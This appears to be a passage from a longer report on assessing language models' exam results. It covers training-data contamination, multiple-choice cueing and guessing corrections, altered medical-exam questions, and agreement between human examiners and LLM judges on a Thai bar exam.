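The search can also flag harmless questions. OpenAI matched the question or its accompanying text and ignored the answer, so a well-known poem on a literature exam could trigger a match even if the question about it was new. The search flagged 92% of the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, on which GPT-4 had one of its worst results.

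AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 blog post, calls OpenAI's method brittle because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. The 0% result for the bar exam therefore does not rule out reworked versions of its questions in the training data. The post recommends using a numerical measure of similarity between texts instead, but concedes that there is no objective threshold for how similar is too similar. OpenAI also did not check the much smaller dataset it used to refine GPT-4 after the main training. Outsiders cannot repeat the search unless the developer publishes the training data.

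### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Anyone can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends. A sharp drop on the newer questions suggests that the model had read the older ones.

The clearest case comes from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The blog AI Snake Oil reports that Horace He, a software engineer, found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. The newer problems might have been harder, so the bloggers tested a narrower range of dates. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, and its main training data ended that month. A change in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. OpenAI had used recent problems for its published Codeforces rating, which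 was below the 5th percentile, so GPT-4's exposure to older problems did not inflate that result.

The method is less dependable when the questions are not direct copies of public text. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the MIT paper) used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of papers. On these, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models and by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three others on a second collection.

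They got a similar result with LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which earlier researchers had seen a clear drop. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed that drop when o4-mini reworded 400 of the benchmark's problems without changing the solutions.

Their explanation is that rewording stops a model from recognising text it has read. To test this, they used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for model-written questions. The gap is large, although 40 papers is a small sample.

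A steady score over time is therefore weak evidence that an exam is uncontaminated, and *Test of Time* states explicitly that the lack of a drop does not rule out contamination. The same caution applies to Polish exams, on which models showed no drop over time. A drop can also mislead, because a model cannot know about events that happened after its training text ended, whether or not any questions leaked. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 7.6 points lower on multiple-choice questions about news events after its cutoff. Exam questions about a new statute or drug have the same problem.

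### Rewording: the 2026 audit of MMLU

In March 2026 Reddy and Karmakar published an audit of MMLU that covered six models and combined three methods. They sampled nine questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all, and first searched for them on the web because they could not search the training data. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results and the correct answer appeared there too. 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

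They regard the web search as a lower bound on exposure, since it misses paraphrases. It can also overestimate exposure, because a page on the web is not necessarily in a model's training data. They estimate that leaks raise MMLU scores by about four points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and then by 0.4, a factor they took from earlier work. They therefore assumed the size of the effect rather than measuring it.

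The second experiment measured accuracy on reworded questions. GPT-4o rewrote about 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects, once as a plain paraphrase and once as an "indirect" version that described key people or things instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, a total drop of 7.0 points. In law the drop was 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%.

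A model that relies on familiar wording would probably score lower on reworded questions, but so would other models if the rewording made the questions harder or removed information. A law question that describes a doctrine without naming it requires an extra step, and the article does not mention any human check of the new versions. Giving both versions to people would help, because the model's training data could not cause a drop in human scores.

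The details give more reasons for caution:

- There were only about 17 questions per subject, so the drop in law amounts to a little over three questions per model.
- GPT-4o showed no drop on the indirect versions and did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, both of which it had written itself.
- DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 29.2% on the originals, when guessing would give 25%. A fault in how the testers collected its answers seems likely.
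- The results by subject start from an average of 66.0% and drop by 11.5 points, although they should describe the same answers as the results by model. The article does not explain the difference.

Reddy and Karmakar link the drop in law scores to heavy contamination, but the contamination rate they cite is for accounting, and professional law is not among the 15 subjects they found most contaminated. The experiment does show that several models are sensitive to wording, which matters to anyone using them, whatever the cause. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points.

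### Memorization probes

A *memorization probe* tests whether a model can reproduce a hidden part of a question. In their third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar used two probes on the 513 questions. In the first, they hid a wrong option, told the model which answer was correct, and asked for the missing text. In the second, they hid the longest significant word in the question. They counted a question as memorized if the model reproduced at least half of the missing option or the exact missing word. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this test.

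They compare this with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word, but a model doesn't guess words at random. Anyone who has studied English contract law will complete "A contract requires an offer, an acceptance and ____" with "consideration", even if they haven't seen the question before. If three of the options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. Reproducing the exact wrong option is harder to explain by guessing and is probably better evidence of memory, but models did this only 14.2% of the time.

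The missing control is a set of questions that the models cannot have seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) includes one for a related probe, in which a model receives the first part of a problem and has to continue it word for word. Anand tested seven models on MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, and on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. All seven models were older than the 2026 problems. Given 60% of an AIME problem, no model reproduced the rest exactly. Given 80%, the models did so 8.6% of the time, or 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. AIME problems often end with a short request that is easy to predict, such as "Find m+n".

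Short endings caused most of the false alarms on MATH-500 too. Under a looser matching standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, was flagged on 31.5% of problems with eight or fewer words hidden, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 hidden. Anand then removed cases in which models from other families had also come close to the hidden text. This eliminated most flags for the other models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was still flagged on 11.4% of the problems, which suggests that it remembered them. He recommends showing at most 60% of a question, hiding at least 15 words, and reporting the false-alarm rate on new questions in the same style.

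The probe can also miss a leak, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly from the first 60% of each problem. A DeepSeek model built on it by distillation showed almost no recall, though it may well have kept some of the benefit of the leak. Leaks are especially hard to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes tests in which researchers deliberately trained such models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. The models' scores rose sharply, but almost all detection methods did about as well as random guessing.

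### How many marks a leak could be worth

Even if the share of leaked questions is uncertain, simple arithmetic limits the damage. Let S be the model's total score and c the share of questions that leaked. In the worst case the model got every leaked question right, and its score on the clean ones is

(S − c) / (1 − c)

A model that scores 90% on 1,000 questions gets 900 right. If 138 of the questions leaked and it got all of those right, it got 762 of the other 862 right, or 88.4%. If 725 leaked and it got all of those right, it got 175 of the other 275 right, or 63.6%. The table applies the formula to other totals, using three figures from the MMLU audit. Web search flagged 13.8% of the questions, 40.7% had some looser overlap with web text, and the memorization probes flagged 72.5%.

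| Total score | Clean score if 13.8% leaked | If 40.7% leaked | If 72.5% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65.2% | 49.4% | impossible |
| 80% | 76.8% | 66.3% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 83.1% | 63.6% |
| 96% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 85.5% |

These are the lowest possible scores on the clean questions. If the model got some leaked questions wrong, it must have scored higher on the clean ones. The bound is only as accurate as the estimate of c. A score on the clean questions also represents the whole exam only if they are about as hard as the leaked ones. The bound is still useful for comparing a model's score with a pass mark. For a model that scored 90% overall to have scored only 60% on the clean questions, at least three-quarters of the questions would have had to leak.

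In the entry marked "impossible", a model that got every leaked question right would score at least 72.5%. The six models in the rewording experiment averaged 61.5% on the original questions, which came from the same benchmark as the probe questions but were not the same ones. Unless the two samples differ greatly, the models must have got many "memorized" questions wrong.

A model that recalls part of a question may not know its answer. It may have read the question without the answer key, or remember only a wrong option. It may also remember the whole question and be able to solve it anyway, as a lawyer can remember a practice question and still know the law. To show that the score depended on the leak, a tester would need new questions of equal difficulty, or the same model trained without the question, which normally only a developer can provide.

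### Questions written after training

Testing the model on a new exam is the most direct check, because the model cannot have copied answers to questions that did not exist when its training ended. The tester still has to trust the stated cutoff, which may not be exact. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of text from after its stated cutoff of September 2021. New exams can also contain old questions. Anand notes that similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems were online before the competition.

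Researchers can write new questions themselves, as one group did for the Thai bar exam. They can also create a private test that closely matches a public one. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite an experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which some families of models, such as Mistral's, were up to 13% less accurate on a private version.

Private tests are harder for outsiders to verify, and tests that change regularly make it difficult to compare this year's models with last year's. The protection also wears off, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that checks can find past contamination but cannot guarantee that a test will stay clean. It recommends recording how long before or after the training cutoff the test was released. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions only as the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading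 them, so that a model could answer them but a developer could not train on them. Each set of numbers would need to be translated for other models.

It was reasonable in 2023 to suspect that GPT-4 did well on exams because it had seen the questions in training, and for Codeforces the suspicion was largely right. AI Snake Oil argued that year that OpenAI had probably not avoided contamination outside the coding tests. It made an exception for the bar exam, which it assumed was newly written. In fact, the multiple-choice half consisted of past questions, although the written half was later than nearly all of GPT-4's training data.

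Having seen the questions does not explain the best recent results. The four models that scored about 96% on Japan's 2025 medical licensing exam could not have seen it in training, because their stated training cutoffs were before its release. The similar results on the 2019 exam are weaker evidence, since a leak can add little to a score already near 100%. New exams have also exposed weaknesses, as the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad did in that spring's models.

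AI Snake Oil also argues that exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble professional work, so a model trained on thousands of old questions may need only shallow reasoning to answer a new one. Writing a new exam doesn't solve this problem. The Japanese result shows that the models can handle new questions of a familiar kind, which supports predictions about the next exam but not about work on a hospital ward. Leaks also remain a serious possibility when a developer claims a narrow lead on an old public test, because a difference as large as the one on GSM8K could easily reverse the order of two models.

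## Testing how much a multiple-choice score owes to the format

A multiple-choice question shows the correct answer along with several wrong ones, so a test-taker who doesn't know the answer can still earn the mark, even on a new exam that no model has been trained on. To estimate how many marks come from the options, testers can correct the score for guessing, hide the question, or change the options and see how far the score falls.

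### How the options help

Medical educators call it *cueing* when a student recognises the right answer in a list but could not have produced it unaided. *Test-wiseness* is the ability to find the answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Pham, Besanko and colleagues measured some of these effects in a mock exam with 263 Australian medical students (*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, 2018). They wrote pairs of questions with the same content, with a flaw in one question of each pair. When the correct option was the longest, students got 66.2% right, against 61.9% on the matched versions without this flaw. Implausible wrong options raised the average from 47.0% to 51.5%.

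A test-taker may also be able to infer the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can. The second route takes some knowledge of the subject, so *BenchMarker* flags a shortcut only when models find the answer without seeing the question and fail to infer what it was.

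Some cues in the answer options are too faint for a person to notice. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without ever seeing the questions. The model scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, a test built around common misconceptions. This shows that the options contain cues, but not that a model without such training uses them.

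### Correcting for guessing

Let p be the share of questions answered correctly, k the share whose answers the test-taker knows, and m the number of options still open when the test-taker has to guess. Then

p = k + (1 − k)/m, which rearranges to k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1)

If a test-taker guesses at random among five options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 80% implies that it knew (5 × 0.8 − 1)/4, or 75%, of the answers. If it can always eliminate all but two options before guessing, the same score implies that it knew only (2 × 0.8 − 1)/1, or 60%.

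Real exams are probably somewhere in between. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* looked at 1,920 wrong options from five-option papers. Fewer than 5% of candidates chose 55.3% of these options, and nobody chose 17.8% of them. That leaves an average of about 1.8 wrong options per question that at least 5% of candidates chose. Adding the correct option makes m about 2.8, so a score of 80% implies knowing about 69% of the answers.

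The formula is too simple because it treats every answer as either known or guessed. A candidate who rules out a drug because it is dangerous in pregnancy knows some medicine, even if the final choice is a guess. Mistaken beliefs can also push a guesser below chance. The correction is best used as a range, which is narrow near the top of the scale. A score of 96%, like those of leading models on Japan's 2025 medical licensing exam, implies knowing 95% of the answers if each guess is among five options, and 92% if it is between two.

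### Hiding the question

A more direct test is to show the model only the options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for appellate judge candidates. Many of the options are complete legal statements. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the civil code's wording. Someone who knew the code could perhaps choose correctly without reading the question.

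Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% of the questions right from the options alone, when chance would give 25%. Ovcharov removed the questions it could often answer this way, and it scored 20.4% on the 8,128 that remained. But stronger models could still answer many of those from the options alone. GPT-5.6 got 51.5% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. Tests found no sign that memory of the published questions explained these results.

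A model can also score above chance by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% because it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score each model would get from its position preferences alone. The difference was 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, but within about three points of zero for most of the 18 other models tested.

The effect on a high score is smaller than these figures suggest. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 got 95.8% on a sample of 400. If it had a 51.5% chance on every question it didn't know, the guessing formula gives

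k = (0.958 − 0.515)/(1 − 0.515) ≈ 91%

With a one-in-four chance, the result would be 94%. Even 91% is probably too low, because recognising the wording of a statute takes legal knowledge, and the model is likely to have less of that knowledge on the questions it can't answer.

Exam writers can prevent the problem. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the options refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got 22.8% of these right, which is no better than guessing. Ovcharov did not test lawyers on the Ukrainian options, so nobody knows whether people could exploit them just as well as the models did.

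### Taking away the help of elimination

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pool the options of several questions to isolate how much of a model's score comes from ruling out wrong options. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, a model receives five questions about one passage and a single list of 20 options, and has to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well, but one that relied on ruling out three weak options now also has to rule out the plausible answers to four other questions.

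Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the researchers instead filled the pool with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test, so the longer list did not cause the drops. Ordinary multiple choice therefore inflates weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Even the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, lost 7.5 points on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

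Removing the options has a larger effect. *From Small to Large* reports an average fall of 31.3 points for twelve models on 2,576 medical questions. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the average score for seven models on one set of diagnostic cases fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. Part of such a fall comes from the change of task, because several diagnoses may be defensible until the options narrow them down, and a free-text answer can be correct but less specific than the answer key.

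### The Polish medical exams

In the largest study of this kind, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (June 2026), Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, including English versions of two of the exams. They altered 26,077 of these in one of four ways and tested 21 models. The table gives the results of the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, except for the open-ended figure, which is its average across all the exams.

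| Alteration | What the model has to do | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple statements | List every true statement, with no ready-made combinations to choose from | 83.5% | 63.0% |
| Multiple answers | Select every correct option, without options such as "A and B are correct" | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Correct answer replaced | Choose "none of the answers is correct", which takes the place of the correct option | 89.0% | 57.0% |
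| Open-ended | Answer without options | not reported | 63.1% |

The model's score fell by an average of 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 points on the Polish ones across the first three alterations. Of the other 20 models, 15 fell further than it did on the English exams and nine fell further on the Polish ones. These averages exclude the open-ended results.

One of the study's examples shows how much the original format can help a candidate. The question lists three statements about chemotherapy, of which the first two are true, and offers the options "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows only that statement 3 is false can rule out three options. Both remaining options include statement 2, so the candidate doesn't need to know whether it is true and has an even chance of full marks by guessing. In the altered version, the candidate has to judge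 each statement separately.

The altered version is also harder because the model has to judge all three statements correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get all three right only 73% of the time (0.9³). A model's score could therefore fall by 20 points on such questions even if it knows the individual facts fairly well.

How the models had to answer may have contributed to the drops in their scores. Where possible, the researchers restricted the output to option letters or statement numbers, which left the models little room to reason first. Some of the lowest scores look like formatting failures. Gemma-3-12B got 41.3% of the multiple-statement questions right on the English exam for medical graduates but only 2.6% on the Polish one, although its scores on the original questions were only about five points apart. The researchers also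 didn't test the flagship commercial models.

Lasik and colleagues found little sign of contamination. They had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the open-ended answers, then compared its verdicts with those of medical experts on 743 answers and got a kappa of 0.649. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. This value is usually considered substantial, but it leaves real uncertainty about the 63.1%. The researchers also reviewed cases in which seven other language models used as judges all disagreed with an expert. Those models tended to accept answers that contained the expected information despite mistakes elsewhere, which the experts penalised.

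### Replacing the correct option

An earlier and much smaller experiment used only the third alteration. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that this was now the right choice, 68 questions remained. The models were told to reason step by step.

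| Model | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures are from the article's table. The article's text attributes three of the falls to different models than the table does. All six models are now old. The two with the smallest falls were the only ones that Bedi and colleagues class as reasoning models.

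Newer models do better on the same kind of question. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models on 100 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 92% to 82%, GPT-5.5 from 94% to 88%, Grok 4.3 from 96% to 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96% to 94%. The prompt mentioned that one option might indicate that the answer was missing, which probably helped them. On 200 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam set, the drops were larger, ranging from 12.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 30.5 for GPT-5.5.

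Models that have to answer immediately still lose many points. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, made the same substitution in 2,382 medical questions and allowed no reasoning before the answer. Of 23 model configurations, 21 did worse. Gemma 4 31B, for example, fell from 82.3% to 65.9%.

Lost guesses alone can't explain the largest falls in score. If GPT-4o had eliminated all but two options on every question it didn't know, its 85.3% would have consisted of about 71% known answers and 15% lucky guesses. Losing every lucky guess would then have lowered its score by 15 points, but it fell by 37. GPT-4o must have missed many questions that the formula counts as known, perhaps because it could recognise the right answer only when it was listed, or because it was reluctant to choose "none".

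The experiment can't separate these explanations, because "none" is the correct choice on every altered question. A model that always chose it would score 100%. In the Polish study, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on these questions in the Polish exam for medical graduates, apparently because it chose "none" too readily. Testers can detect this by mixing in questions where "none" is an option but the correct answer is still present. Eltahir and colleagues did so with QuALITY. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose one of the remaining answers on 10% of the questions whose correct answer they had removed, and chose "none" on 18% of the questions that still had a correct answer.

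### Would people do worse too?

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" changes the task, though Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which reasons through a medical problem should still score the same because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains that when "none of the above" is correct, a candidate has to compare each option with every possible answer that isn't listed. On a question about the best treatment, removing the best option may make the second-best one correct. The clinician's check, which left 68 of the 100 questions, guards against this. Lasik and colleagues chose which questions to alter by searching for patterns in the text, which is less likely to catch the problem.

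People often find such questions harder as well. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* reaches that conclusion from a mathematical model of test-taking and says that nearly all published experiments agree. In Klapproth (2025), *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, a test taken by 128 students became harder when it included "none of the above". The size of the effect is less certain. *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses* describes the evidence as mixed and often dependent on whether "none" is the right answer. Pham and colleagues found no significant difference for questions with "none" or "all of the above", but they had only ten pairs of questions to compare.

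None of the studies that altered medical questions for models gave the same questions to human candidates. Without human scores for comparison, a 30-point drop in a model's score can't be taken as 30 points of missing knowledge. Researchers could fix this by giving both versions to people whose original scores are close to the model's, with each person seeing only one version of any question. If the people's scores also fell by 30 points, the altered exam would just be harder. If they fell by 12, the remaining 18 points of the model's drop would need an explanation specific to the model.

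## Grading essays by rubric and measuring examiner agreement

In an essay question, a model has to write its own answer, with no options to recognise or rule out. A grader then has to turn a page or more of prose into a mark, and two competent graders may give it different marks. How far readers can trust a model's essay mark therefore depends on how the graders produced it and how closely they agreed.

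### How an essay becomes a mark

AQA's *GCSE History Mark scheme* (2020) sets out how one English exam board marks a history exam that pupils sit at about 16. The examiner reads and annotates the answer, then chooses a level, which is the board's word for a band. To do this, the examiner starts at the lowest level and moves up as long as the answer meets the next level's description. If an answer has features of two levels, the examiner picks the one that fits best overall. The examiner then chooses a mark within the level by comparing the answer with a sample that the lead examiner has marked.

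One eight-mark question asks why the creation of the National Health Service was significant. A pupil who writes only that everybody could now have health care is at level 1 (1–2 marks). Explaining that people previously had to pay a doctor or rely on charity reaches level 2 (3–4 marks). Level 3 (5–6 marks) requires developed reasoning about at least two aspects, and level 4 (7–8 marks) requires explaining how those aspects relate. An answer that is mostly at level 3 but has a little level 4 material should get 6.

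Exam boards also check the examiners while they mark. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes how boards in England do this. Senior examiners have already marked about one in twenty of the answers an examiner receives, but the examiner can't see their marks. An examiner whose marks differ from theirs by more than a set tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. For some long answers, two examiners mark the same work independently. At some boards the candidate then gets the higher mark if the two marks are close, while at others the senior examiner's mark stands.

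Essay marks remain uncertain even with these checks. Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017 to estimate how likely candidates were to get the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given them. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification but only 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Few candidates were more than one grade away from the senior examiners' grade.

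### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases in which two graders reach the same verdict. In GDPval, a test built from job tasks, experts agreed 71% of the time. The measure is easy to understand but depends heavily on how fine the scale is. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists the marks out of ten that three examiners gave to the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Examiners A and B gave the same mark to only four answers, or 27%. But if 5 or more counts as a pass, they agreed on pass or fail for 12 of the 15, or 80%.

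| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| A fails | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A passed 60% of the answers and B passed 80%. If both had handed out passes at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a pass 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8) and on a fail 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2), or 56% in total. Kappa is the observed agreement, p_o, minus this chance agreement, p_e, divided by the largest value that difference could take:

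κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly everybody passes. Two graders who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. Weighted kappa also counts small disagreements less than large ones. On the full ten-point scale, weighted kappa was 0.38 for A and B, and 0.75 for B and examiner C.

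*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of graders. It compares the disagreement between marks for the same answer, D_o, with the disagreement between marks picked at random from the whole set, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Disagreement between two numerical marks can be measured as their squared difference. The three examiners gave one of the Thai answers 1, 7 and 8, so the squared differences are 36, 49 and 1, which average 28.7. All three gave another answer 9, so its average is 0. The average is 5.97 over all 15 answers and 9.31 over all possible pairs of the 45 marks. Alpha is therefore 1 − 5.97/9.31, or 0.36. It has the same scale as kappa, and a negative alpha means that graders differed more over the same answer than random marks would.

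### Eight models in a Thai bar exam

The examiners were legal professionals qualified to mark for the Thai Bar Council. Before the exam, they wrote three new questions on partnership and company law, with reference answers, so none of the language models could have trained on them. Forty-two law students and practitioners had three hours to answer by hand, without electronic aids. Eight language models, instructed to write like a student, answered the same questions. The researchers put the models' answers into the same booklet format, removed all names and shuffled the booklets. The examiners did not know that any of the candidates were models. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question.

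The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and the people 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best human candidate. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. By these totals, three models reached the conventional pass mark of 15, although the article's text mentions only two. Fifteen of the 42 people passed.

The models did worse than the people on question 1, about partnership debts (3.0 against 3.9 out of 10), and better on the other two. Both groups scored poorly on question 1, but only A, the strictest examiner, marked it, so the question may have been hard or A may have been harsh. Comparing models with people is safer than comparing questions, because the same examiner marked both groups' answers to each question.

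Graders using the Bar Council's official rubric judge whether the conclusion matches the model answer and how good the reasoning is. Together, these two judgments give eight tiers, each with its own range of marks.

| Conclusion | Unusable reasoning | Somewhat acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model answer | 0–1 | 2–5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
| Differs from it | 0 | 1–2 | – | 2–4 | – |

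The rubric gives more credit to a wrong conclusion with good reasoning than to a right one with unusable reasoning. But it does not define "good" or "unusable", so examiners have to rely on their training and experience.

### The missing citation

For the second part of the study, the researchers took all three answers from each of five candidates, including Claude 4.6 Opus. The two examiners who had not yet marked a given answer marked it without seeing any other marks. Twenty-six language models, or *LLM judges*, also graded each of the 15 answers, using the same question, rubric and model answer as the examiners. The researchers studied three leading judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, in the most detail.

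| Question | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three leading judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1: partnership debts | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 2: directors' authority | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| 3: annulling a shareholders' vote | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 together | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The figures are imprecise because there are only 15 answers. The 95% interval for alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the judges. The judges' lead is probably real, since it appeared in 98.5% of random resamples of the answers. But the lead comes entirely from question 2, and mostly from three answers to it. Without those three, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges.

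In question 2, a company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette has not yet published it. Two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The seller can still demand payment from the company, because section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who act in good faith. In the three disputed answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but, according to the researchers, never cited that section.

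| Disputed answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A treated the missing section in the first answer as decisive and the reasoning as close to worthless. B thought the candidate had made the good-faith argument without giving the section number. The rubric has no rule for this case, so it can support either view. On these three answers A averaged 1.3, while B and C averaged 6.7 and 7.2. General severity doesn't fully explain this gap, because on the other 12 answers A averaged 5.5, only a little below B's 6.3 and C's 6.1.

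Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. The remaining judge, a small model called GPT-5.4 Nano, came closest to A, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the other 5.5. No judge applied A's reading to all three answers.

### Why agreement among the judges is not accuracy

LLM judges can agree closely and still be wrong, just as graders who all mark by word count can. For the disputed answers, the rubric does not determine a right mark, and how a grader reads it can decide whether a candidate passes. The pass mark is 15. A candidate with 9 points from the other two questions would finish on 10 with A's mark for the first disputed answer and on 16 with B's.

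Researchers often choose an LLM judge by picking the model whose marks are closest to the average of a human panel, which can hide this problem. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that when two of three examiners share an interpretation, this method favours judges that share it too. A model that marked like A would look inaccurate and be rejected. The remaining judges would agree closely with each other and with the majority, so nobody would notice the gap in the rubric.

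Judges can also give the same mark for incompatible reasons. On the second disputed answer, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave 7. In their justifications, Claude credited the candidate with relying on section 1023/1, while GPT-5.4 Pro noted that the exception was not explicit. At least one of them seems to have misread the answer, but a comparison of marks alone would show perfect agreement.

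Consistency between runs is not enough either, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. When the researchers repeated the grading three times, Claude's marks were almost identical (alpha 0.998). Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, leaving most of the scale unused. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 because their conclusions were correct, even though it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments.

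A weaker argument in the study is that a model's exam result does not predict how well it will judge. The evidence is that Grok 4.1 Fast, which came last of the eight models in the exam, sided most strongly with examiners B and C over A. But the measure subtracts a judge's correlation with A from its average correlation with B and C, so lower agreement with A raises a judge's score. When the correlations with all three examiners are averaged instead, the three models that did best in the exam rank highest, with 0.68, 0.64 and 0.57. The other five are between 0.27 and 0.55. Eight models and 15 answers are too few to establish whether exam results predict judging ability, but the figures don't support choosing models that did badly in the exam as judges.

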